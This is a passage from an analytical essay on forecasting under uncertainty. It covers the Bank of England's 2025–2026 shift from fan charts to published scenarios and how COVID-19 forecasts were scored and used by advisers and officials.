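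Poor models matter more for scenarios than for fan charts. David Aikman pointed out that the Bank had drawn its fan charts without using its macroeconomic model, which suggested it had doubts about the model. A scenario describes events that haven't happened, so staff can't base the numbers on past forecast errors and have to rely on models.

The economist Charles Goodhart objected that the number of possible scenarios is huge, and that choosing among them is "even more ad hoc than the fan chart". A central bank could steer readers by publishing only scenarios in which it gets inflation back to 2%. Aikman asked whether the Bank would be trying to reassure people or to convey real uncertainty, and suggested that staff could use models to search for the shocks that would cause the MPC most trouble. He also suspected that Bernanke wanted something more modest than full alternative futures (such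 as one in which AI speeds up growth). Bernanke seemed to mean sensitivity analysis, in which staff change one or two assumptions to see how far the forecast moves.

Others regretted the loss of probabilities. Michael Grady of Aviva Investors called removing the fan charts and the numbers on the balance of risks "a retrograde step". Aikman added that anyone could check over the years whether inflation had fallen inside the bands as often as the charts implied, and he did not see how to check scenarios this way. Kate Barker accepted that the fan charts had probably outlived their usefulness, but thought scenarios would be worse at conveying uncertainty about how a known shock feeds through the economy.

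Goodhart's objection that scenarios are ad hoc applies to the fan chart too, because the MPC chose its skew by judgement. The complaint that scenarios leave out probabilities is harder to answer, because the Bank said only that fan charts had failed in practice. That is a reason to present probabilities better, not to stop giving them.

There was also a technical dispute about how scenarios should treat interest rates. Ben Nelson argued that each scenario should include the MPC's response. Peter Westaway warned that share prices, house prices and the pound already reflect the rates that markets expect. If staff put a different rate path into a scenario, today's asset prices would have to change too, and the forecast's starting point would no longer match the real economy.

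Some watchers were more interested in what Bernanke had not recommended. Jagjit Chadha found it odd that Bernanke had not asked the MPC to publish its expected path for interest rates, or a "dot plot" like the Federal Reserve's, which shows where each policymaker thinks rates should go. Adrian Pagan replied that in Australia people had treated a likely path as a promise. Jack Meaning of Barclays wanted the staff to be responsible for the forecast, so that it would no longer have to serve as both an input to the decision and an explanation of it. Aikman and Barwell (2026), in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, still list these among the matters the review left unaddressed.

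### The new format

The Bank of England changed its report in stages. Its *Monetary Policy Report November 2025* (2025) contains a central projection, then a discussion of risks, then scenarios. According to Pepperstone's *November 2025 BoE Review* (2025), the projection now represented a majority view on the MPC instead of the committee's "best collective judgement", a phrase nobody had defined. In February 2026 the Bank called the central projection a "reasonable baseline" if neither of its two main risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, materialised to any great extent.

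The minutes also changed. Reuters reported that in November 2025 the Bank set out each member's views for the first time, after a 5–4 vote to keep Bank Rate at 4%. Members could now disagree with the forecast in an official document. Clare Lombardelli immediately did so, worrying that inflationary pressure was stronger than the central projection captured, according to MNI's *On Hold, But Rate Outlook Leaning Lower*. Catherine Mann argued that rates should stay put in both the upside and the downside scenario. This is a good use of scenarios, because a decision that is the same in each one doesn't depend on which is more likely.

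The statements were also useful to traders. Davis (2025), in *BoE Review*, concluded from them that the vote had been clear-cut for every member except Governor Andrew Bailey, and that he was therefore the one to watch before the December meeting.

### Three scenarios for an energy shock

War in the Middle East soon tested the new approach. Before the war, the Bank of England had projected that inflation would fall to about 2% by the third quarter of 2026. By late April oil had risen from $64 to about $100 a barrel, and staff expected 3.3% inflation instead. The Bank published three scenarios that month and declined to call any of them central.

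The scenarios differ mainly in energy prices and in "second-round effects", the further wage and price rises that follow when workers and firms try to recover what the first rise cost them.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price: peak, then level it falls to | $108, $72 | $108, $81 | $130, $92 |
| Gas price per therm: peak, then level it falls to | 114p, about 60p | 114p, 86p | 211p, 104p |
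| Household spending | Weaker than in past energy shocks | As in past shocks | As in past shocks |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and lasting |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Peak unemployment | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.7% |

In Scenario A, energy prices follow futures markets throughout. In Scenario B, they follow futures for six months and then take a path halfway between the futures and the flat line the Bank had assumed before 2023. For Scenario C, staff chose prices that options traders treated as possible but unlikely.

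Staff estimated the second-round effects in scenario B with a model by Bernanke and the economist Olivier Blanchard, in which higher energy prices raise people's expectations of inflation and then their wages. For scenario C they also altered COMPASS so that recent experience of high inflation influences households and firms, because inflation would have fallen too easily in the unaltered model.

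All three sets of inflation figures assume the interest rate path that markets expected in April, which rises from 3.75% to a peak of 4.2% in 2027 and falls to 4% by mid-2028. The 2.6% inflation at the end of Scenario C therefore assumes that the MPC would let a much worse shock pass with no extra response, which it did not intend to do.

Staff illustrated possible responses with simple rules that raise Bank Rate when inflation is too high and lower it when the economy is weak. Between February and April, markets had raised their expected path for Bank Rate by about 0.55 percentage points on average. That was more than the rules suggested for A and within their range for B. For C, the staff's illustrative path took Bank Rate to about 5.25% by early 2027, which would weaken the economy and increase the risk of recession. This approach partly met both Nelson's and Westaway's points, since it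 kept the market path in the main figures and presented the responses separately.

The Bank gave no probabilities, but the staff's six-month forecast offered a hint, since it matched A and B and would have been higher under C. Readers who wanted to know what inflation to expect still had to guess the odds. If they gave A a 40% chance, B 50% and C 10%, the weighted average for mid-2027 would be about 3.3%. Swapping the chances of A and C would raise it to about 4.1%.

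### The same scenario, different votes

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026) records an 8–1 vote to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%. Seven of the nine members cited the scenarios by letter to explain their positions.

Bailey, Lombardelli and Sarah Breeden put most weight on B, and all three would want a stronger response if C occurred. Dave Ramsden gave A and B equal weight. Alan Taylor's view was close to A, and he expected to hold rates for some time and then cut them. Megan Greene thought second-round effects would probably be at least as large as in B, and that inflation might end up between B and C. Swati Dhingra did not rule out any of the three scenarios.

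The other two members disputed the scenarios themselves. Mann thought the staff had overestimated how much the economy would weaken and how quickly inflation would moderate. She voted to hold but called it an "active hold". Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, thought second-round effects could be stronger than in any of the scenarios, and he alone voted to raise rates.

These statements give much more information than a fan chart could have, and they partly address the worry of Ben Nabarro of Citi that scenarios would let members "duck" questions of strategy. But the scenario letters alone did not determine what any member would do. Ramsden said he would consider raising rates under Scenario B. Dhingra said in May that policy was probably already tight enough to avoid a rise if B took place, according to investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026).

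Members who agree about the economy can still disagree about how much unemployment they would accept to bring inflation down faster. To illustrate this, staff varied the weight that a policymaker puts on keeping output steady, which changed the recommended Bank Rate within any one scenario by between half a point and a full point. That is a large difference for a committee that usually moves in quarter points, and assigning probabilities to the scenarios would not remove it.

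### The central projection returns

The vote to hold was 7–2 in June, as the Miami Herald reported, and 6–3 in July. By July most members thought the range of likely energy prices had narrowed, and that month's report again had a central projection, between an "adverse" and a "milder" scenario. The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026) shows that members relied on scenarios much less in July. Taylor placed himself between the central projection and the milder scenario, but Bailey, Dhingra, Lombardelli, Ramsden and Mann did not mention the scenarios in their statements.

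The three members who wanted a rise in July, Greene, Mann and Pill, used an argument suited to unknown odds. They cited research finding that preparing for strong second-round effects and then reversing course does less harm than preparing for weak ones and being wrong. But the argument still needs a rough probability. If an unnecessary rise does one unit of harm and a missing rise does two, raising rates is the better bet only when the chance of strong effects is above one in three. The majority may have accepted the research but thought strong effects less likely.

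Fighting escalated again, and in November the MPC raised Bank Rate to 4%, with one member voting for 4.25%. The Bank of England now projected inflation of around 5% in mid-2027, well above the 3.2% in Scenario B and not far below the 5.6% in Scenario C. The three members who had put most weight on B in April could not have known that energy prices would fall and then climb again. Greene's guess of somewhere between B and C looks closest so far.

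The April scenarios were less accurate about the strength of the economy. In all three, unemployment rose to at least 5.5%. In November the Bank expected 4.8% at the end of 2026 and a later peak of 5.1%, because activity had held up better than expected. None of the three had allowed for this, because they varied household spending only by making it weaker. This is a small example of what Goodhart was worried about. Mann had made the objection in April, but she could do so only by criticising the whole set of scenarios.

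November's two scenarios are spread more evenly around the central projection. At the end of 2027, inflation is 4.0% in the central projection, 5.5% if energy prices rise again and 3.6% if demand weakens. Inflation in the central projection then ends the period at 1.8%, which experienced readers would take to mean that markets expect slightly too many rate rises. The staff's rules now show roughly the same thing openly, with rate paths somewhat lower than the market's in later years.

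The fan chart also appeared, around the central projection. Staff base its width on forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, and the MPC no longer uses its skew to express the balance of risks. Readers therefore get the spread of likely outcomes from the chart and the possible causes from the scenarios, but nothing connects the two. They can't tell, for example, how likely the MPC thinks 5.5% inflation is, leaving energy prices aside. In April, when uncertainty was greatest, there was no central projection, so there was no fan chart and no probabilities for inflation three years ahead.

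### The European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve

The European Central Bank (ECB) was publishing scenarios alongside a baseline before Bernanke's review. Its staff published them in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and again in June 2025 to show the possible effects of US tariffs. That same month the ECB adopted a strategy statement that commits it to weighing risks as well as the most likely path, partly through scenarios. But the ECB does not publish individual votes, so outsiders cannot match a scenario to a policymaker's decision as they can at the Bank of England.

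At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve still published its dot plot, along with bands around the median forecast based on past errors. Policymakers say separately whether they think the risks lie more to one side. Fed staff have long written alternative scenarios, but the Fed keeps these and the rest of the staff forecast secret for five years. In May 2025 Bernanke proposed publishing both promptly. The Fed's dots are anonymous and come without reasons, whereas the Bank of England publishes policymakers' reasons under their names but gives few numbers.

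### How people judged the change in 2026

Michael Brown, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, called the scenarios in the April report "too disparate to provide any signal at all" (*April 2026 BoE Review*, 2026). Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) noted, however, that traders cut the number of rate rises they expected by the end of the year from 3 to 2.6. They may have been responding to the vote or to the members' statements as much as to the scenarios.

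Milliken (2026), writing for Reuters, reported all three scenarios with their conditions, inflation paths and interest rates. This was better than the coverage in October 2020, when one curve out of four dominated the news, but a single article for financial readers doesn't show what the wider public took in.

Former MPC members were more favourable, saying in Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* that the approach still suits very uncertain times. Their view deserves some weight because they know how hard it was to combine nine outlooks into one forecast. But they were judging how well the method fits the problem, and there are no results yet to judge it by.

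One economist who could not contribute to Aikman and Barwell's collection told them that judgements about the economy, rather than presentation, had caused the inflation of 2021 and 2022, and that those judgements would have driven policy in any format. The 2026 minutes do not refute this. Members changed how they argued, but those who wanted higher rates in July were mostly those who had been most worried about inflation in April.

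The Bank thinks a change in interest rates has its largest effect on inflation after about 18 to 24 months, so the April 2026 decision to hold can't be assessed properly before late 2027. Economists will then have to estimate how the same nine people would have voted if they had seen a single forecast and a fan chart.

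## Scored forecasts: how accurate the models were and how well they stated doubt

Researchers have scored millions of older forecasts, most of them about COVID-19, though nobody can score the Bank of England's April 2026 scenarios yet. They check how far each forecast fell from the outcome and whether its uncertainty interval was the right width. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

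### How to score a forecast

An error of 50 deaths in a week is large for Vermont but small for California, so researchers compare a model's errors with those of a naive benchmark, which usually assumes that next week will be the same as last week. If the model misses by 30 deaths on average and the benchmark by 50, the model's relative error is 0.6. A relative error above 1 means the benchmark was more accurate than the model.

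Researchers test the intervals by measuring their coverage, which is how often they contained the outcome. For 95% intervals, coverage should be about 95%. But a forecaster could game this measure, reaching exactly 95% by giving an extremely wide range 19 times out of 20 and an extremely narrow one the other time.

The interval score is harder to game, and lower is better. It starts with the width of the interval and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

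score = width + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the nearest end

where α is the probability that the forecaster left outside the interval. For a 50% interval α is 0.5, so each unit of distance costs 4 points. For a 95% interval it costs 40.

Suppose that two forecasters give 50% intervals for next week's hospital admissions.

| 50% interval | Width | Score if 600 people are admitted | Score if 300 are admitted |
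|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 400 | 200 | 200 + 4 × 200 = 1,000 | 200 |
| 100 to 700 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The narrow interval scores better for any outcome between 100 and 500, the same below 100, and worse above 500, so false confidence improves a forecaster's score only by luck.

With the multiplier of 4, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the 50% interval they actually believe. Raising the top of the interval by one always adds one point to the penalty, but saves four points whenever the outcome is higher still. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher outcome is more than one in four. The same applies at the bottom, so the forecaster should stop with a quarter of the probability beyond each end, leaving 50% inside the interval.

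Most of the studies below use the weighted interval score, which combines the scores of several prediction intervals with the error of the central forecast. The score is measured in deaths or patients, so large states and large waves dominate the average unless researchers adjust for them.

### IHME in the spring of 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts of deaths, hospital beds and ventilators for every US state in late March 2020. White House officials mentioned its work at the 31 March briefing where Deborah Birx showed her slide of projected deaths.

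*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's next-day death forecasts. On 30 March, only 27% of states had a death count inside IHME's 95% interval. The share was 33% on 31 March, 24% on 1 April and 49% on 2 April. Newer data did not make the intervals more accurate. Those for 1 April contained 43% of states' counts when made three days ahead, 37% two days ahead and 24% one day ahead.

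IHME revised the model in early April, and coverage rose quickly, reaching 100% on 17 April. This was because the intervals had become much wider, while the central forecasts were no more accurate than before. In early May IHME narrowed the intervals, and coverage for 2 May fell to 45%.

*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) examined forecasts of New York's daily deaths in spring 2020 from four models, including IHME's. Only 10.2% of the forecasts came within 10% of the actual count. IHME's model was the only one to forecast intensive-care beds early on. The intervals it gave between 25 and 31 March for 1 April were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, but all of them lay above the actual number. From the third week of April its forecasts were too low, and late that month it forecast that New York would need no intensive-care beds by mid-May. IHME's first model fitted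 a smooth curve to the death counts, and a curve that comes down as fast as it went up would produce this kind of mistake.

Some of the criticism is harsh, because daily death counts are very noisy. Chin and colleagues found large differences between five sources for New York. After a correction, one showed a negative number of deaths for 19 April. IHME had designed its forecasts to help hospitals plan for the peak, so missing one day's count in one state was not a serious failure. But the intervals should have been wide enough to allow for noisy counts, and the forecasts of beds, which hospitals needed most, were also poor.

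Other forecasters admitted more doubt at the time. In five surveys between 16 March and 4 May 2020, researchers asked experts how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports combined central estimates between 150,000 and just over 250,000, well below the 336,802 deaths that were reported, but all five 90% intervals contained the outcome. The 16 March interval started at 6,000 deaths, which made it too wide to be of much use to a hospital manager. Because all five intervals were for the same outcome, they are closer to one test than to five.

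IHME later replaced its model, and the new one did better. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021), by IHME's own team, compared seven global models. For forecasts made in October 2020, IHME's typical error was 9.4% at six weeks and 24.6% at twelve, among the best of the group. These are errors in total deaths since the pandemic began, a forgiving measure because most of those deaths had already happened when the forecasts were made. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020), which presented a rival model, reported smaller errors than IHME's in 12-day forecasts of state deaths on all six dates it compared between May and September. Both teams were evaluating their own models, so both had an interest in the result.

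### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect COVID-19 forecasts from anyone who submitted them in a standard format. By May 2022 it had received more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams submitted forecasts every week, before the outcomes were known, so they could not later hide the ones that proved wrong.

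The main evaluation of the death forecasts is Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. It covers 28 models' forecasts for each state, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The benchmark forecast was the latest weekly death count, with an interval based on past week-to-week changes. The table shows a few of these models.

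| Model | Score relative to the benchmark (lower is better) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submitted models combined | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| IHME's later model | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| Naive benchmark | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

Eighteen models beat the benchmark. IHME's beat it comfortably, but its 95% intervals missed 41% of the time, about eight times as often as they should have. The epiforecasts model's coverage was close to the benchmark's, but its score was the worst of all, presumably because some of its forecasts were far off.

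The hub did much worse with cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer et al., 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts and found that only seven of 22 teams beat the benchmark at state level. When cases were rising in the winter of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave, the 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases less than half the time. The benchmark always predicted no change, which is a bad forecast in a growing epidemic, but it beat most teams in those periods because its intervals were wider.

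Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because cases rise a few weeks before deaths do, and there is no comparable early signal for cases. But by the time deaths start to rise, the infections behind them have already happened, so case forecasts would have been more useful to officials deciding on restrictions.

### Further ahead, and when the trend turns

Errors grew quickly as models forecast further ahead. Four-week death forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had roughly three to four times the one-week error. Intervals were wider at longer horizons, but their upper limits were still too low. Cramer and colleagues found that the models underestimated the chance that deaths would start to rise again.

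The models did better against the benchmark at longer range, however. Eleven had a better average score than the benchmark one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. Last week's figure predicts next week well but next month poorly, so models had more to add four weeks ahead.

The models were also weak at turning points. They forecast too few deaths as a wave grew and too many as it shrank, as happens when a model extends the recent trend. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change. Friedman and colleagues found that the typical error in the predicted date of a peak in deaths was 8 days for forecasts made a week before the peak and 29 days for those made eight weeks before.

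Most forecasters in Germany and Poland had the same trouble in early 2021, but two Polish teams that simulated individual people anticipated the fall in Polish cases. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* attributes this to careful modelling of restrictions and to what the teams had learned from earlier restrictions in Poland.

Turning points matter most to ministers, but scoring forecasters only on those would favour anyone who predicts a dramatic change every week, as Cramer and colleagues point out. A fair test also has to include the weeks when little changed and such predictions were wrong.

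### England's medium-term projections

The six-week projections that Patrick Vallance showed on television in October 2020 came from SPI-M-O's weekly combination of models. SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (2020), from ten days earlier, shows each model's results as a coloured bar, thick for the middle half with thin ends extending to 90%, and the combined results as a black bar. Every page of charts carries a note that the projections are not forecasts. For deaths, SPI-M-O gave only the middle half of the combined results as its consensus view, and outcomes should fall outside that range half the time.

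Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, scored the projections made between November 2021 and December 2022. They acknowledge that the projections, which assumed no change in policy or behaviour, were not meant as forecasts. But England had almost no legal restrictions in that period, so the policy assumption mostly held.

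The combination had the best overall coverage for hospital admissions, and its coverage was closest to the target for projections about a week ahead. Errors were largest around peaks. The worst were on 5 January 2022, in the first Omicron wave, when the group was so uncertain that it published projections only two weeks ahead. All the models tended to project too many admissions. Those with the narrowest intervals, including Imperial's and one of the Cambridge models, had the worst coverage.

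This record is useful, although most of its authors worked on the projections. It starts a year after the October 2020 projections, when the last lockdown was over, so it cannot show whether those projections were good or whether the tendency to project too many admissions already existed when ministers were still deciding on lockdowns.

### What combining models gained

In both countries the combined forecast was rarely the best on a given day but almost never bad. Cramer and colleagues found that it ranked in the top half of models for more than three-quarters of its predictions and was the only one to beat the benchmark in every state. In England it had a better typical score than every individual model except one from Edinburgh, and its worst score was better than any other model's worst.

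Combining models helps partly because some of their errors cancel, and partly because their disagreement indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Some methods preserve more of that information than others. Suppose one model gives a range of 100 to 200 deaths and another gives 400 to 500. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 250 to 350, a range that neither model supports. Pooling the two sets of possibilities gives roughly 100 to 500. SPI-M-O pooled its models. The Forecast Hub averaged at first, then from July 2020 took the median at each probability level, which limits the effect of a single extreme model.

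SPI-M-O combined models numerically only for the medium-term projections and R. For every other question, at least two groups worked separately and then discussed their results, according to *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021). The winter curves of October 2020, with their peak above 4,000 deaths a day, therefore did not have the protection of being combined numerically.

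Combining models cannot remove an error they all share. The combined US death forecast also lagged when the trend in deaths changed direction, and in some waves, including Florida's and North Dakota's, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

### Scenarios and the self-defeating warning

Scenarios are harder to score because their conditions may never come true, sometimes as a result of the scenario itself. In the invented example at the start, a modeller projected 8,000 hospital beds, with a range of 6,200 to 11,300. The minister brought in restrictions and the region needed 480. If the range was a 90% interval, each bed between the outcome and the range adds 20 points to the range's width, so the score is 5,100 + 20 × 5,720, or 119,500. A modeller who had said 300 to 700 would have scored 400. But if the minister had believed that modeller, he or she would not have brought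 in restrictions, and the region would have needed thousands of beds.

When officials act on a warning, they can prevent what it predicted, so warnings with more authority may score worse. Scoring scenarios properly means separating errors in the assumed conditions from errors in the model.

The most serious attempt to do so looked at the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a sister project of the Forecast Hub, which published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round after the first had four scenarios, built from two uncertain factors with two values each. For example, a round might combine vaccine uptake of 70% or 80% with a more or less transmissible variant. Four to nine teams projected all four scenarios 12 to 52 weeks ahead, and the hub pooled their results.

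Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored the projections only for "plausible scenario-weeks". They excluded every week after an unanticipated variant reached half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenario, or sometimes two, whose assumptions about vaccines and variants were closest to what happened.

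Unexpected variants invalidated the scenario assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Teams usually needed about five weeks to produce their projections after the hub settled the scenarios. When Omicron appeared, the hub abandoned one round before publishing it.

In the plausible weeks, the combined projections had 39% to 58% less error than the naive benchmark. They did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which is unsurprising because those forecasts used much newer data. The combined 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, compared with roughly 40% for a typical single model. Howerton and colleagues call this coverage "near target levels", but that is generous because the intervals missed about four times as often as they should have.

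For planners worried about the next wave, the most discouraging result in the study was how rarely the projections caught a rise. When cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising, the central projection showed a rise only 24% of the time, a fall 23% of the time, and no clear change otherwise.

The method also has weaknesses. Researchers chose the plausible scenarios after the event, which gives the hub an advantage that forecasters don't have. The chosen scenario had the best score in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so in the others a scenario with worse assumptions did as well or better, probably by luck. The hub also lacked good enough data to check its assumptions about restrictions. When people heed a warning, it works mostly through restrictions and people staying at home out of fear, so the method handles surprise variants well but hardly deals with self-defeating warnings. Howerton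 and colleagues suggest rerunning old models with the conditions that occurred, which would be a better test.

A projection could score badly and still be useful. In the summer of 2021 the hub correctly warned that Delta would probably cause a resurgence in the US, but its scores for those rounds were the worst of the project because it got the size and timing of the wave wrong. The Omicron rounds scored very well, possibly because early South African data had informed the scenarios and American behaviour stayed fairly stable. SPI-M-O's Omicron scenarios for England overshot, probably in part because people there changed their behaviour.

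For some decisions, the difference between two scenarios matters more than the projection for either one. Two later rounds compared the effects of different booster policies and informed the September 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters to a wide range of ages. Only one of those policies could be carried out, so nobody could observe the difference in their effects.

### The Bank of England's errors

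Part III of Ben Bernanke's review compares the Bank of England's forecasting record since 2015 with those of the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, and the central banks of Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. It also compares the Bank with outside forecasters of the UK economy. Accuracy had worsened to a similar degree everywhere, so Bernanke mostly blamed global shocks and concluded that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable".

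Part III is a relative test, so a forecaster can pass it by doing as badly as everyone else. It also helps to compare the Bank with a naive forecast. In May 2021 the latest inflation figure was 0.7%. A forecast that inflation would stay there would have missed December's 5.4% by 4.7 points, while the Bank's missed by a little over three. The Bank therefore did better than the naive forecast even in one of its worst years, though one comparison can't show that it usually did.

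Kenneth Wallis, who had objected to centring the fan charts on the most likely value, tested their early calibration in a 2003 paper. The forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated, but those for a year ahead spread out too quickly, which overstated the MPC's uncertainty. The MPC had also overestimated the risk of high inflation. John Galbraith and Simon van Norden looked at a longer period in 2012 and found that the growth forecasts had little or no ability to warn of weak growth beyond the current quarter, partly because statisticians later revise the growth figures.

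The fan charts were too wide in the calm years and too narrow in 2008, when output fell far below the lowest band. IHME repeated this pattern within six weeks. It widened its intervals after its forecasts missed in March, then narrowed them before its forecasts missed again in May. Intervals based on recent errors tend to be widest just after a shock.

Central banks also have far fewer chances to learn. The Forecast Hub scored more than 14,000 of its combined death forecasts. The MPC publishes four forecasts a year, but because year-ahead forecasts overlap, they amount to about one independent test a year. If a fan meant to contain inflation 90% of the time really contained it only 80% of the time, it would still have a 63% chance of missing four times or fewer in 20 independent years. A fan that really did contain inflation 90% of the time would have a 96% chance. Two decades of data would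 therefore usually be too little to tell the two fans apart.

Combining forecasts would probably not have helped the Bank either. Epidemic models erred in different directions often enough for an average to help, but UK inflation in May 2021 was higher than all 33 forecasts in a Reuters poll, so any average of them would have been too low.

### Did authority follow accuracy?

Measured accuracy couldn't have guided the choice of model in March 2020, because nobody had scored any forecasts yet. IHME had numbers for every state, including the beds and ventilators that governors were asking about, and this probably mattered more than any evidence that the numbers were accurate. Of the four models that Chin and colleagues tested in New York, the one from Los Alamos National Laboratory had the best-calibrated intervals, but it started on 16 April, eleven days after the last state to lock down had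 done so.

Chin and colleagues also connect inflated estimates of bed demand to New York's directive of 25 March, after which hospitals sent more than 4,500 COVID patients to nursing homes. IHME published its first forecast for the state that same day, so if projections drove the directive, most of them must have come from other groups.

New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said on 24 March that he operated "on facts and on data and on numbers and on projections". Two months later he said of the early projections, "They were all wrong." He had given up on projections altogether instead of turning to a better model, just as the Forecast Hub was about to publish its first combined death forecast.

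The CDC's behaviour fits the idea better. It published the hub's combined forecasts on its website, but stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021 because their prediction intervals had repeatedly missed the actual case counts during surges. This is the clearest case in the record of a forecast losing authority because of its score. But the CDC stopped about a year after coverage, the share of outcomes that fell within the intervals, had collapsed in November 2020. The last set of case forecasts it published, as Omicron took off, had the worst scores of all.

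Within the modelling groups, a model's accuracy did not formally affect its influence. SPI-M-O weighted all models equally. The Forecast Hub tried giving more weight to models with better recent scores, but for cases this did no better than the unweighted median, probably because the hub had little past data for setting weights and teams submitted inconsistently. The team with the best forecasts of cases stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta arrived, so nobody knows whether it would have remained the best.

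The Bank of England's forecast has authority because the people who set interest rates approve it. Large errors led to a review and a new format, but the Bank did not switch to a rival forecast. No rival was an obvious replacement, since the rivals had made similar errors.

Health officials in 45 of 50 US states and territories still expect predictive modelling to be useful for their decisions in the next emergency, according to a survey reported in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*. The hubs may help most in practice by allowing scoring to start in the first weeks of that emergency, while officials are still choosing which model to rely on.

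## What advisers, modellers and officials say about how models were used

The people involved know most about who asked for a forecast, whether ministers understood it, and what other advice ministers had that week. Scoring the forecast can't show this. Many of those people have given evidence to Hallett's inquiry or answered researchers' questions.

### The witnesses and their memories

Hallett relied on written statements and public hearings, where lawyers could show witnesses their own emails from 2020. Two research teams also questioned modellers and officials, but could not show them their emails.

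For *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*, McCabe and Donnelly (2021) emailed a short survey to 174 people, most of whom had attended SAGE, its modelling group or the Scottish equivalent. Between January and March 2021, 46 replied. They also interviewed 11 people, including former government advisers and experts in science communication. Donnelly belongs to the same Imperial College research centre as Neil Ferguson, so she was not a complete outsider.

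*How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 27 people from 13 countries and territories, held between April 2023 and May 2024. Fifteen were modellers, nine policymakers and three scientific advisers. The researchers chose people for their roles and left out countries where modelling had little or no influence on national policy, so the findings can't show how common a view was or why some governments ignored models. With about two interviewees per country, one person's opinion can easily be mistaken for a national one.

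There is little evidence beyond personal accounts on whether models helped. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, a 2025 review, screened about 4,000 studies and found 33 that assessed how useful models had been to decision-makers. All 33 relied on subjective reflection.

The evidence of the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse suggests that hindsight can change what people say. On 11 March 2020 he wrote to John Edmunds, a fellow member of SPI-M-O, that he had described the policy of flattening the epidemic's peak to Scottish policymakers as "possible, but it would be good fortune as much as anything". At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he said he had not thought the policy viable and compared it to aiming a hosepipe while holding it two feet from the end. He explained that he had been blunter in other messages. That may be true,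 but the email is safer evidence of what he told officials.

Woolhouse said he had supported the lockdown on 23 March because hospital admissions and deaths were doubling so quickly, not because of model outputs. He came to doubt that it had been necessary only after seeing Google's movement data, which showed that people had already sharply cut their time away from home.

Witnesses also defend themselves, since modellers have reason to blame the questions they were asked and officials have reason to blame the modellers' answers. Admissions that reflect badly on the speaker therefore deserve more weight. One example is Edmunds's statement that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns because he was unsure they were politically acceptable.

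### What officials asked for

Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that "we cannot make a policy-neutral model". To project hospital admissions six weeks ahead, a modeller has to assume how many contacts people will have in week four, which depends partly on whether the government closes schools in week two. Assuming no change in policy is still an assumption about policy. Medley said that if nobody tells the modellers what the government might do, "we have to make it up."

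Medley said that the government had failed to share its policies or explain which outcome it would count as a success. He also said that in February and March 2020 officials seemed to be making up the strategy "on the hoof", and that it wasn't clear what the plan would be. Officials may therefore have had no settled plan to share, whereas the headline of openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'* suggests that they had the information and kept it back.

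Hallett concluded that the lack of stated objectives and "red lines" made advisers conservative about which measures they modelled. Wales had the same problem. Robert Hoyle, a government scientist, asked about the strategy at his first advisory meeting and learned that it was essentially to reduce harm. He felt it never became any clearer.

Woolhouse complained that nobody asked modellers how the government could avoid a lockdown while limiting illness. If the government had stated that goal, modellers could have compared packages of milder measures. He might have overestimated how well these would have worked, but modelling them would have been a reasonable way to find out.

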